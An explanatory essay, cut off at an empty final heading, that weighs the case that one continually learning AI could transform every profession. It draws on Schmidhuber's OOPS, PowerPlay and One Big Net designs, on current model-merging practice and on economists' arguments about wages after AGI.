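# Would one AI that keeps learning new skills transform every profession? The case for and against

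## What the claim says

Continual learning is the ability of a computer system to learn tasks one after another, keeping the skills it already has and using them to learn later tasks faster. People do this all their lives, but today's AI models do it badly. Some researchers hope to build a single system that does it well. Such a system would be a general problem solver, meant to take on any solvable task, whereas an ordinary program handles only the kind of task its makers had in mind. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has thought about how to build one since the 1980s, gave the broadest version of this goal in the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2018. He said that whoever builds a machine that learns to solve ever more complex problems has basically solved all of them.

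The claim about professions applies this ambition to paid work. It assumes that a single AI can keep adding skills without limit, that it can learn any work that consists of processing information, and that every profession is largely work of that kind. It concludes that the AI will transform every profession. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, gives a more guarded version, in which one continual learner could in theory learn every job in the digital world, and perhaps physical jobs too if the advance extends to robots.

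Digital work has information as its inputs and outputs, and a person could in principle do all of it through a computer. Translating a contract is digital work, unlike laying bricks.

### The four steps, with accounting as the example

The claim is a chain, and it needs every link:

1. Someone can build one learner that keeps gaining skills and keeps the old ones.
2. That learner can learn all computational work.
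3. Every profession consists largely of computational work.
4. Once a system can do the work, people use it for the work.

Accounting illustrates each step in the claim, from task to job to profession. Reconciling a bank statement is a task, a single piece of work. All the tasks that one bookkeeper does make up a job. Accounting as a whole, with its exams and licences, is a profession.

An AI that keeps learning new skills could learn to record invoices, then to prepare tax returns, then to merge the accounts of twenty subsidiaries, and would still record invoices correctly afterward. The same system would also read X-rays for a hospital. A product designed for accountants would not count as this kind of AI, however good it was.

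A system can learn all of accounting's computational work only if it also masters the parts that have no known right answer to check against. An accountant who sets money aside for unpaid bills is guessing which customers will never pay, and may not find out how good the guess was for a year or more. Learning needs some signal of success, and here the signal comes late and partly reflects luck.

Accountants spend most of their day on documents and figures, so accounting is one of the easier cases for the view that professions consist of computational work. But auditors also visit warehouses to count stock, and a named person signs the audit opinion and is legally responsible for it. This step is hard to establish for every profession, since what holds for accountants may not hold for midwives.

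Firms may not use the system even for work it can do. A firm may hesitate to hand over its tax returns because its insurer objects or its clients want a person to call. Its records may also be in old software that the system cannot reach.

The claim fails if any step fails, but the consequences depend on which one. If nobody can build a single AI that keeps learning new skills, companies could still sell one AI for tax and another for audit, and accountants might notice little difference. If some computational work proves unlearnable, accountants keep that work and lose the rest. If the profession turns out to consist mainly of responsibility and trust, the system takes over the paperwork and the profession continues. If firms decline to use the system, its ability changes nothing. Because all four steps must hold, someone who thinks each is 80 percent likely, given the steps before it, should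 put the probability of the whole claim at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent.

### How much is "transform", and how far is "without limit"?

"Transform" can mean at least three things, listed here from weakest to strongest. AI could change a profession, so that people do the work differently, as accountants did after the spreadsheet arrived. It could mostly automate the profession, so that machines do most of the tasks while people check the results and handle unusual cases. Or it could replace the profession, so that employers no longer hire people to do the work.

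Many disagreements about AI and work come from confusing the transformation of a profession with the replacement of its workers. The Transformer article quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks language models stuck at roughly their current level, with no continual learning, would still have a "transformational impact". The same article warns that a continual learner deployed at scale could make human workers obsolete. A reader can consistently accept Mowshowitz's view and reject the warning, because a profession can change beyond recognition and stay fully staffed. The two claims also need different evidence. A survey showing that most accountants use AI every week would be good evidence that accounting has changed, but very weak evidence that AI is replacing accountants.

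A mostly automated job often still needs a person because of a bottleneck task, which limits the output of the whole job once everything else is fast and cheap. Suppose reviewing and signing take an accountant one hour in ten, and software makes the other nine hours of work instant. The accountant can then serve at most ten times as many clients. Whether accountants lose their jobs depends on whether that many clients want the service.

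"Without limit" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the designers do not decide in advance which tasks the system will learn. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay for newcomers to the field, further distinguishes continual learning from open-ended learning. Continual learning is mainly reactive, meaning that the system adapts to whatever stream of data it receives. This is enough for an AI to cope with next year's tax law. In open-ended learning, the system invents its own challenges.

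The phrase can also mean that the system never loses an old skill. People do not meet that standard. In the Transformer article, the writer describes passing calculus twelve years earlier and expecting to fail a test on it now. For the claim about professions, it is enough that the system keeps the skills it uses regularly and can recover the others easily.

In the strongest sense, ability has no limit, so the system improves at each task indefinitely and surpasses the best human. Schmidhuber's remark about solving all the problems suggests this sense, but the claim about professions doesn't require it. A system that matched a competent accountant at accounting and a competent radiologist at radiology would satisfy the first two steps for both fields, even if it never improved further. Mathematicians have proved that no general method exists for certain problems, but this doesn't refute the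 claim about professions, because accountants don't solve those problems either.

### How a present model learns

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which consists of a vast number of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. In training, a program runs examples through the network and gradually shifts the weights towards values that produce better output. By the end, the weights store what the model has learned. Developers then adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, before freezing them and releasing the model.

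From then on, nothing a user types changes the weights. Telling a model that it did a good job has no effect on them, as Transformer notes. For now this is useful, because if every conversation changed the model, malicious users could train it to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users could make it forget what it had learned.

Anything the model learns after release must therefore come through its input. If a firm pastes in two pages of rules for classifying expenses, the model will classify that day's expenses by those rules. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning improvement that comes from text in the current input, with no change to the weights. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model long since superseded, could take in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to about 25 novels according to Transformer. But the model doesn't retain the rules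 when the session ends, so someone must supply them again.

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a file system. It can save its own notes to a file and load them the next day. Chatbots that appear to remember a user work similarly, by consulting a separate database. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body, which do not improve his ability to remember.

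Developers release improved versions of their models, sometimes with further training every few weeks. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* classes this as a release schedule, closer to software updates than to learning, and reports that no company yet uses models on a large scale that update their weights from users' data as it arrives. If an accountant corrects the model in March, the correction will not be in its weights in April unless the developer collects it and trains on it.

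The main obstacle to continued training is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of old skills when a neural network trains on new ones. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989. A network stores its skills in overlapping sets of weights. Training adjusts these weights to reduce errors on the new task, and the standard procedure doesn't preserve the values the old task needed. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting but also stops the network from learning. Researchers have various methods for easing this trade-off, such as mixing old examples in with the new.

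Continual learning is supposed to let a system keep its old skills and use them to learn new ones faster. The effect of having learned one task on learning or doing another is called transfer. It can be helpful, as when a Spanish speaker picks up Italian quickly, or harmful, as when a British driver in France drifts to the left side of the road. Without helpful transfer, a learner would have to start every profession from nothing and would gain little from being one system instead of many. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and called this a very fundamental problem.

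On-the-job learning is narrower. It means getting better at a particular position through experience and feedback in it. A new waiter can carry plates on the first evening, but after a month he also knows how the cooks want orders written and which regulars are in a hurry. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel had argued that models lack this ability. He had tried them on small writing jobs, such as tidying transcripts and picking out clips to post, and rated them five out of ten. The lack of improvement bothered him more than the score. Users can rewrite the instructions, but in Patel's experience this helped a model far less than feedback helps a human employee.

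Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagrees about the remedy. He expects developers to reach something indistinguishable from human learning just by continuing to scale up their systems. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, has a stricter standard for human-level learning. He told Transformer that a system would have to gather its own training data from new experience, work out for itself what problem it faces, and absorb the result without overwriting what it already knew.

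### The first General Problem Solver

The wish for one program that handles everything is nearly as old as AI. In 1957, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS. *GPS*, a textbook chapter about it, describes the vision as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description. The method was means-ends analysis. GPS compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an operator (an allowed action) that would reduce it. If something blocked the operator, GPS applied the same method to the obstacle. Nilsson (2010) illustrates this with a boy called Sammy, who is at home and should be at school. Driving would get him there, but the car's battery is dead. The program looks for a way to get a working battery, finds that calling a mechanic would do it, and then returns to the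 drive.

GPS was general only across problems that came with a "suitable description". For each class of problem, programmers had to write by hand the operators, the differences that mattered, and the table linking the two. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents a version with only two complete sets, one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. Adding another took "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". Newell went through what trigonometry would require, choosing it because it was so close to logic. A single operator for simplifying expressions had once taken about 200 instructions. Liu asks the learner to work out what the problem is, but with GPS the programmer had to do all of that.

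GPS also did not accumulate skills. It worked with one package at a time, and when it switched, it erased the old package's entries from its working memory. In *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (1959), Newell and Simon were already considering how such a program might learn, but Newell took another quarter of a century to combine learning and problem solving in a working system. That system was Soar, a successor to GPS that he built in the mid-1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, who later recounted his career in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992). Soar could turn the result of slow, general reasoning into a quick rule and use that rule the next time.

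## How one network is meant to collect skills

The General Problem Solver needed a programmer to write operators for each new class of problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber's designs replace the programmer with a search, in which the machine tries many small programs, keeps one that works, and builds on it for the next task. He has worked on versions of this idea since 1987, when he described a system meant to learn better ways of learning. The technical case that a single system could keep gaining skills rests on three later designs, from 2004, 2011 and 2018.

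### Dividing the search time

Suppose a computer has to find a program that solves a puzzle, and can check whether an answer is right. It could test every possible program, but some run forever, so it needs a rule for when to stop each one. The mathematician Leonid Levin published such a rule in 1973. It assigns each program a probability, usually higher for shorter programs, and gives the program that fraction of the total search time. If no program solves the puzzle, the computer doubles the total time and tries again.

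Levin's search starts from scratch on every puzzle. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a design, known as OOPS, that adds a memory. When OOPS finds a program that solves a task, it freezes the program so that nothing can alter it later. On the next task, it spends half its time on programs that add new instructions to the end of the most recently frozen program. It spends the other half on fresh programs, which can still call any frozen program as a subroutine or edit a copy of one.

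OOPS tests the extended programs only on the new task, because they cannot fail the old ones. It adds an instruction only when a running program goes past its last instruction. On an old task, the frozen part finishes before reaching that point, so the added instructions never run. Fresh programs don't have this guarantee, so OOPS has to test them on every task so far if the aim is one program for the whole series.

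"Optimal" has a narrow meaning here. Suppose a working program has probability P and takes t seconds to run and check. A search that gives every program exactly its share of the time reaches this one after t/P seconds. OOPS takes at most about eight times as long:

search time ≤ 8 × t / P

The factor of eight is 2 × 2 × 2. One two comes from splitting the time in half, another from repeatedly doubling the time limit, and the last from undoing whatever each failed program did to the computer's memory. If a program runs in one second and has a probability of one in a million, OOPS will find it within 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Hard problems remain hard, because a long program has a tiny probability unless old solutions can supply most of it.

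Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. With 71 basic instructions and a week on a personal computer, OOPS got no further than three disks.

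He then had it start with an easier problem, hoping to teach it about recursion, in which a program calls itself on a smaller version of the same problem. Given a number n, OOPS had to write n ones followed by n twos, for every n from 1 to 30. It solved the first five cases with increasingly clumsy extensions of one program. On the sixth, it dropped that program and found a short recursive one that works for any n. The remaining 24 tasks took about 20 milliseconds, and the whole series took about 0.3 days.

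When OOPS went back to the Towers of Hanoi, it solved the one-disk puzzle in under a millisecond but needed more than a day for two disks. By about the third day it had found a ten-instruction program for three disks that also worked for any other number. It went on to solve the puzzle with 30 disks, which takes 1,073,741,823 moves, while AI planning programs of the time tended to fail with more than 15 disks. Over the four days, OOPS tested about 94 billion program beginnings.

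The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of all the instructions in the earlier ones-and-twos program, including the ones needed for recursion. The Hanoi program does not call the earlier program, and doing so would not have helped. Schmidhuber calculated that raising the probabilities made the solution about 1,000 times faster to find, taking days instead of years. This is a clear case of helpful transfer, since practice on one problem changed where the system searched on another.

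OOPS also depended on a good teacher. Schmidhuber chose the practice problem and raised the starting probabilities of some instructions he expected to be useful. He pointed out that with hindsight he could have kept only the seven instructions that matter, and OOPS would have solved ten disks in under an hour without practice. OOPS can't break a hard task into easier ones to practise on, and a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than going straight to the last one. The method also has to undo the effects of every failed attempt, which is possible in a simulation but often not with a real robot.

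Faster computers would help only to a limited extent. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limits of physics, might in one minute find a solution that needed 200 bits of new program. A solution that needed 300 new bits, about as much as 38 letters of text, would stay out of reach for centuries. This kind of learner can therefore make large advances only through a series of small steps, and something has to supply those steps.

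### Letting the system choose its next task

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a system that finds its own new tasks. The system searches for a new task together with a change to the solver, the program or network that does the tasks. It accepts the pair only if the old solver could not do the new task and the changed solver can do both the new task and every earlier one.

This test fits in one line. Let S(s, T) be 1 if solver s can do task T within the time and storage that the task allows, and 0 if it can't. After n tasks, the system accepts a new task T and a changed solver when

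[1 − S(old, T)] × S(new, T) × S(new, T₁) × … × S(new, Tₙ) = 1

If any factor is zero, the product is zero. A hypothetical solver that is just a list of rules for handling numbers might learn three toy tasks: doubling a number, adding one, and doubling then adding one.

| Proposed task | Proposed change to the solver | Old solver fails it? | New solver does it? | Earlier tasks still work? | Verdict |
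|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double a number | Write a doubling rule | Yes | Yes | There are none | Accept |
| Double the number 7 | None | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Add one | Write over the doubling rule | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Add one | Write a second rule beside the first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Double, then add one | Call the first rule, then the second | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |

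The first rejected proposal teaches the solver nothing, because the doubling rule already covers 7. The second is a small example of catastrophic forgetting. The last task requires almost no new learning, because the solver already has both parts.

A new task can also be an old one done faster or with less storage. The system takes the first pair that passes, so it tends to pick tasks that are quick to invent, solve and check. Schmidhuber compares this to infants, who play with whatever is new to them but not too hard, and later use the skills for things they need.

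He also lists drawbacks. The search doesn't look ahead, so a long run of easy tasks can delay a hard and valuable one. It could in principle go on inventing trivial tasks forever by storing each new skill in an unused part of the solver. Schmidhuber answers that storage runs out, after which the same code has to serve several tasks. He expects new tasks to become harder to find as the old ones accumulate.

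A second version of PowerPlay relaxes the test. It combines the time, storage and failures for all the tasks so far into one total, and accepts a change if that total falls by more than a set amount. The system may then lose some of an old ability if it gains more elsewhere.

The strict test also treats the same job under new conditions as a new task. The system can't rerun an old task under conditions that no longer exist, so it checks whether the new solver gives the same outputs as before for the recorded inputs. An accounting system, for example, would still be tested on last year's tax return with last year's answers, and it would have to learn this year's law as a separate task.

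In *First Experiments with PowerPlay* (2012), Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tried the idea on small neural networks. In one experiment, the network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1 and kept inventing new points that it got wrong. At first a straight line could separate the two labels, but the boundary had to bend as the invented points accumulated.

In the other experiment, a network with 1,120 connections moved a small window around a photograph of the city of Lugano. For each task, it had to start from a given input, move the window or leave it still, and stop in a particular internal state. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the network learned 340 tasks of its own making. Of these, 67 were new skills, and the other 273 simplified the network or reduced the computation its existing skills needed. It lost none of its skills, because the test doesn't allow that. A typical skill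 used about 600 connections, but learning a new one changed only 2.9 on average, so nearly all of each new skill came from what the network already had.

These skills had no practical use. Srivastava and colleagues gave the network no outside tasks, and left it to future work to test whether a system that had played for a while would learn a user's tasks faster. Schmidhuber had already conceded that the self-made skills would not help with some outside tasks and might even slow the search. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022), a later study in the same line, found that self-invented experiments led to effective exploration in an environment that gave rewards. That partly supports the hope that play helps with outside tasks, but it doesn't show that such a system could learn a profession.

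### Putting every skill into one network

In the Lugano experiment, PowerPlay found new skills by changing a few connections at random and seeing what happened. This is hopeless for large networks, which have too many weights. Schmidhuber (2018), in *One Big Net For Everything*, proposed using trial and error only to discover a skill, and a much faster method to store it. He called the network ONE. To learn a new skill, it goes through four steps:

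1. Copy the network as it is now.
2. Train the copy on the new task by trial and error, and don't worry if it forgets other things.
3. Record what went into the copy and what came out during successful attempts. These records are called traces.
4. Retrain the original network to reproduce the new traces, together with the traces of all old skills that are still worth having.

The fast method in the last step is gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Trial and error shows only how well an attempt went, but a trace gives the right output at every moment, so the training program can calculate which way to change each weight to reduce the error. Retraining also needs no further contact with the outside world, so a robot that has learned to carry a cup doesn't have to practice again for the skill to be added to the main network.

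In the second step, half the time goes to a new network with no skills, in case the old skills hinder learning. The network can also use records of failed attempts to learn how its surroundings respond to a given action, though it shouldn't imitate those attempts.

Schmidhuber gives an example of a robot in a maze that must obey spoken commands. Learning to recognise speech by trial and error would take far too long. But one copy of the main network can easily learn to always go to the north-east corner, ignoring the speech, and another can learn to always go to the north-west. During retraining, the main network gets both sets of traces along with the sound of the matching command, and gradient descent connects each command to its route.

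### Why compression should create shared parts

The fourth step is also supposed to make later skills easier to learn. The network has limited room, and the training program can reduce it further by penalising large weights or removing connections. If two skills share a part, storing it once takes less room than storing it twice. Schmidhuber expects the limited room to lead to shared subnetworks, which then serve as subroutines for skills the network learns later.

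*PowerPlay* (Schmidhuber, 2013), the journal version of the earlier design, gives the example of a person who receives an enormous stream of images while walking through an office. The most compact way to store them is as a three-dimensional model of the room plus a record of where the eyes were pointing. Someone who built the model only to save storage space could also use it to find the door.

The mathematical argument uses K(q | p), the length of the shortest program that produces solution q when solution p is available. Suppose q takes 40 bits from scratch, but only 10 once p is in memory. Searching from scratch means choosing among 2⁴⁰ candidates, about 1.1 trillion, while building on p leaves 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The second search will usually finish far sooner, provided the short program also runs quickly. In Schmidhuber's example, even though a robot's arm is very different from a person's,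 a network that has learned to represent videos of people putting toys in boxes has much of what it needs to make a robot do the same.

This explains why shared structure would be valuable but doesn't prove that the network will learn it. The mathematics applies to a systematic search through programs, whereas ONE learns by gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to find the most compact solution. Two skills can also have little in common, in which case compressing them together only reduces accuracy.

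*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) compared one model trained to predict what happens next in 26 Atari video games with models of the same size that each learned a single game. The shared model predicted less accurately because it had to spread the same number of weights over 26 games with little in common. But making it bigger never hurt it, so the usual remedy of adding weights was still available. Schmidhuber's design also allows the network to grow. Growth eases the shortage of weights, but compression depends on that shortage, so the two are in some tension.

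One Big Net For Everything is a proposal, and Schmidhuber reported no experiments with it. The case for it in 2018 therefore rested on its separate parts having worked elsewhere.

### The price of keeping old skills

The fourth step has an obvious problem. If the network replays every old skill each time it learns a new one, then the first skill takes one round of training, the second takes two, and the thousandth takes a thousand. The total for 1,000 skills is

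1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,000 = 500,500

rounds, compared with 1,000 if each skill needed training only once. For 10,000 skills the total is about 50 million. A learner that is meant to cover every profession would need a great many skills, so it can't simply replay everything.

Schmidhuber's first answer is to have the system list the skills that use each connection and, after a change, retest only the skills that use the changed connections. If each new skill affected 20 old ones, 1,000 skills would take about 21,000 rounds. PowerPlay's search also favors changes that affect few old skills, since these are the quickest to check. This is why the network in the Lugano experiment changed so few connections at a time.

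This works best when skills are separate, but the design is supposed to make them share parts. If 500 skills rely on one subroutine, changing it means retesting all 500. In the Lugano network, every skill that Srivastava and colleagues examined used the same 110 connections from the inputs, so changing any of those could have affected the whole collection. OOPS avoids this problem by never altering old code, but its store only grows, and useful pieces become harder to find. Schmidhuber suggests a compromise for ONE, which is to let weights that have stayed steady through many tasks change only slowly.

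His other answer is to choose what to keep. The network drops the traces of a skill once it has learned a better way to do the same thing, or once the skill is no longer worth having. It can also replay only some of the remaining traces in each session. If it replays at most 50 old skills per session, the total for 1,000 skills falls to 49,725 rounds. By the end, each old skill would be replayed in only about one session in 20, and it might fade in between. Schmidhuber accepts that no single session will store everything perfectly and relies on repeated sessions to improve performance on all the tasks.

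Merging new skills in batches takes even less training. If the network learns each batch of 100 skills on separate copies and then retrains on everything at once, it reaches 1,000 skills in ten retraining sessions, which take 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 rounds. But skills in the same batch can't build on each other.

### How developers merge specialists now

Developers of large AI models now do something close to this. They train several specialist models, each on one kind of task, and then train a single model to imitate them all, which is called distillation. The trial-and-error stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

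The closest match to One Big Net is a chemistry model called ether0. According to *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), its developers trained seven specialist models by reinforcement learning, collected 186,010 of their written solutions, and trained one model on these in a single pass. This follows the 2018 recipe, in which separate networks learn by trial and error and their stored traces are used to train one network by gradient descent. The developers then added a final round of reinforcement learning on all the tasks together, which took four days on 384 high-end chips.

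The Chinese company DeepSeek works in a similar way on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent work and following instructions, which the developers then merge into one model. For the merger, the student model writes its own answers instead of learning from stored traces, and learns word by word how the experts would have continued them. This method, called on-policy distillation, trains the student in situations that its own mistakes have led to, which a record of an expert's successes would rarely contain. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a comparable process with experts in seven areas, including using tools and handling long texts.

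Schmidhuber also wanted the main network to learn from earlier versions of itself. Nvidia does this with its Nemotron models. Its developers run reinforcement learning on one area after another, in an order chosen to limit forgetting. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that this order helps a great deal but that some abilities still drift as the number of areas grows. The developers therefore pick the saved version of the model that was best in each area and use these versions as teachers to restore what was lost.

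Two projects on AI agents that operate ordinary software give some evidence that learning skills separately and merging them later works better than learning them all at once. *SEAgent* (2025) first trained one agent by reinforcement learning on several programs together, and this agent did worse than specialists trained on one program each. It then trained a single agent on the specialists' successful runs and refined it with more reinforcement learning, and this agent beat the whole set of specialists. *CODA* (2025) reports the same pattern, with a student model that surpassed the four specialists it learned from. In these cases, combining the skills seems to have added something, as Schmidhuber's argument predicts. However, the programs all ran on a computer screen and had more in common than bookkeeping and radiology do.

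Developers also mix old material into new training. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes adding 110,000 examples produced by the original general-purpose model to the insurance training, so that the new model would keep its general abilities. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that reinforcement learning on a single area could lower a model's results in others, while training on a mixture of areas improved results in all of them.

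In on-policy distillation, the student must still generate new answers, the teachers must process them, and the student must train further for every specialist. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a way to use less computation when merging two specialists that started from the same model. Each specialist processes its own good answers once, and a program then calculates the merged weights directly, one layer at a time. The merged model kept most of what each specialist had gained in mathematics or coding, and on average it was more accurate than either.

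These methods rely on the specialists being closely related models. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), for instance, all five started from one model, so they shared a structure and vocabulary that made merging possible. The developers also decide which skills to teach and merge the specialists before release, and the weights then stay fixed. Schmidhuber's network would instead repeat the whole cycle for every new skill, for as long as it was in use.

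## Why such a learner would reach every profession

Even if someone built the network that Schmidhuber proposed, and it kept adding skills for as long as it was in use, that alone would not bring it into accounting, radiology and midwifery. The simplest argument that it would reach these professions starts from the word "general".

### From more general to fully general

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2018, Schmidhuber qualified his remark about solving all problems by adding "at least all the solvable problems". He named two limits. One is physics. The other is a result that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931: any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The argument then has two premises and two conclusions:

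1. A machine that keeps learning to solve harder problems will eventually solve every problem that logic, physics and its computing power allow.
2. Every piece of computational work is a problem of this kind.
3. The machine will therefore learn all computational work.
4. If every profession consists largely of computational work, the machine will be able to do most of the work of every profession.

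The second premise is the safer one, because people already do this work with brains of limited size.

The first premise is harder to defend. A machine could learn a new card game every day forever, becoming more general all the time, and never learn to audit a company. To rule this out, the learner needs a method that is certain to reach any solvable problem. Such methods exist in theory, and Marcus Hutter devised one around 2002 in Schmidhuber's lab. Take the problem of finding the shortest route through n cities. If some method provably solves it in about n⁵ steps, Hutter's method also takes about n⁵ steps, plus a fixed number of steps to find the proof. That extra number doesn't grow with n, so it hardly matters for very large problems. But Schmidhuber conceded that it is far too large for everyday problems.

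The systems that work in practice learn by gradient descent, and in his words they "aren't universal at all". Schmidhuber had already accepted this trade-off in PowerPlay, which he meant to be practical rather than universal. So the first premise has been proved only for machines that nobody can use. Whether it holds for usable machines depends on how they perform.

Schmidhuber has made bolder predictions about the problems AI will solve than about the jobs it will change. In 2017, he told the consulting firm BCG that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, and that the human cortex had about 100,000 times as many connections as an artificial network of the time. Closing that gap takes five tenfold increases, or 25 years, so he expected networks with as many connections as a cortex, at the same price, by 2041. He expected many superhuman results along the way, even without better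 algorithms.

In the same interview, he pointed out that people had for decades predicted that robots would cause mass job losses. Yet Japan, Germany, South Korea and Switzerland had many robots per person and low unemployment. He had been saying since the 1980s that it is easy to predict which jobs will disappear but hard to predict which new ones will appear.

This precedent may not apply to his own machine. A factory robot does one kind of task, so the people it displaces can move to work that robots can't do. A general problem solver could learn the new jobs too. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Their example is prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models. It consists of deciding what output one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and trying again, all of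 which people did long before AI models existed. If most new jobs are like this, a machine that has learned the existing ones would already have some of the skills it needs.

### Ten thousand copies at work

Patel thinks people underestimate what would follow if AI models could learn on the job. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he imagines billions of humanlike AIs that can "copy and merge all their learnings". He credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with a picture of how this might work, in which agents do different jobs and then bring what they have learned back to a central "hive mind" model that trains on all of it in batches.

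Suppose 10,000 copies each work 1,000 hours in a year. Together they gather 10 million hours of experience, while a person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years gathers 80,000. If a problem comes up once in a million hours, that person has about an 8 percent chance of ever encountering it. The copies encounter it about ten times in one year, and after the merger every copy benefits from that experience.

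Having many copies can also make up for slow learning. A reader commenting on Patel's essay suggested that a group of AI agents might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something, and still learn faster because so many copies are collecting it. In the example, 5,000 working years divided by 1,000 equals five human years of learning per calendar year. The commenter added that the agents couldn't learn to win a war this way, because there aren't 1,000 wars to send the copies to.

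The sum means little unless the copies' learning can be merged. Schmidhuber's 2018 design suggests one way to do this, which is to train one network on the records of what its copies did. But lessons from different workplaces can conflict. If one client wants expenses sorted by date and another by project, a model that learned the average would please neither. In the arrangement Patel describes, the agents can stay specialised, sharing a core of ability while each keeps the knowledge it needs for its own job.

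The experience must also be varied. If all 10,000 copies reconcile much the same bank statements, the 5,000 years may contain only a few weeks' worth of lessons. Patel expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

Clients also have to allow this sharing. A law firm that advises on a takeover can't let the details reach an agent working for the other side. If nine clients in ten refuse to share, the 5,000 years shrink to 500. Refusals will probably be most common in fields such as law and medicine, where confidentiality matters most. Extra copies also don't shorten the wait for slow results, such as whether a customer eventually pays.

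Patel also argues for the last step of the claim, that firms would use an AI once it could do the work. Firms hire people constantly, even though a new employee needs months to settle in and may turn out to be a bad hire. An AI worker could read the company's messages and files in minutes, and a copy of a proven model would carry little of the usual hiring risk. He therefore takes slow adoption as a sign that the models can't yet do the work. His argument explains why a firm would want such a worker, but it doesn't address licences or legal responsibility.

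He expects this to happen gradually. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also expected rival companies to copy any breakthrough quickly, so there might be several hive minds instead of one, though that would make little difference to an accountant.

### An economy that no longer needs people to grow

The economist Pascual Restrepo starts where the other two arguments end, with machines that can do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what would then happen to growth and wages. He has two premises:

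1. For every kind of work, there is some finite amount of computing that can do it. This is his definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI.
2. The total amount of computing keeps growing without limit.

He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more and more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing even if the amount stays fixed. His examples include hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges, and perhaps the work of academic economists.

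Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until automating it was worthwhile. People may still do such work alongside the machines. They may also remain the only ones doing some supplementary work, because so many people are available that wages stay too low to justify automating it.

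Wages don't fall to zero, because computing has other uses. Suppose it takes 10 units of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could otherwise produce $5 of output. Employing an accountant for an hour frees $50 worth of computing, so she earns $50. If 100 such accountants are the entire workforce, they earn $5,000 an hour in total. With 1,000 units of computing, total output is $10,000 an hour and labour's share is half. With 99,000 units, each accountant still earns $50 an hour, but total output is $500,000 and labour's share is 1 percent.

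In the limit, labour's share of income falls to zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed".

His own figures give a rough idea of how far off that limit is. He puts the economy's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. His lowest figure for a human brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight billion brains would total 8 × 10²⁴, about 8,000 times the capacity of today's computers. The comparison is rough because a computer may need much more or much less capacity than a brain to do the same job.

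Restrepo also concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up their own economy without AI and produce what they used to. This argument assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. If land is scarce too, the group would have to compete for it with the AI economy. Restrepo also compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in their reply, *Discussion*, that today's economy is already partly automated, and they doubt that workers would gain from automating the rest. Individual professions could lose even if workers as a whole gained.

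If computing is scarce, wages in each profession adjust gradually. If computing is plentiful and the only limit is what the AI has learned, a profession's wages fall suddenly when the AI learns its last remaining task. A cheap continual learner that mastered one profession after another would cause this sudden drop in each.

### The assumption that does the work

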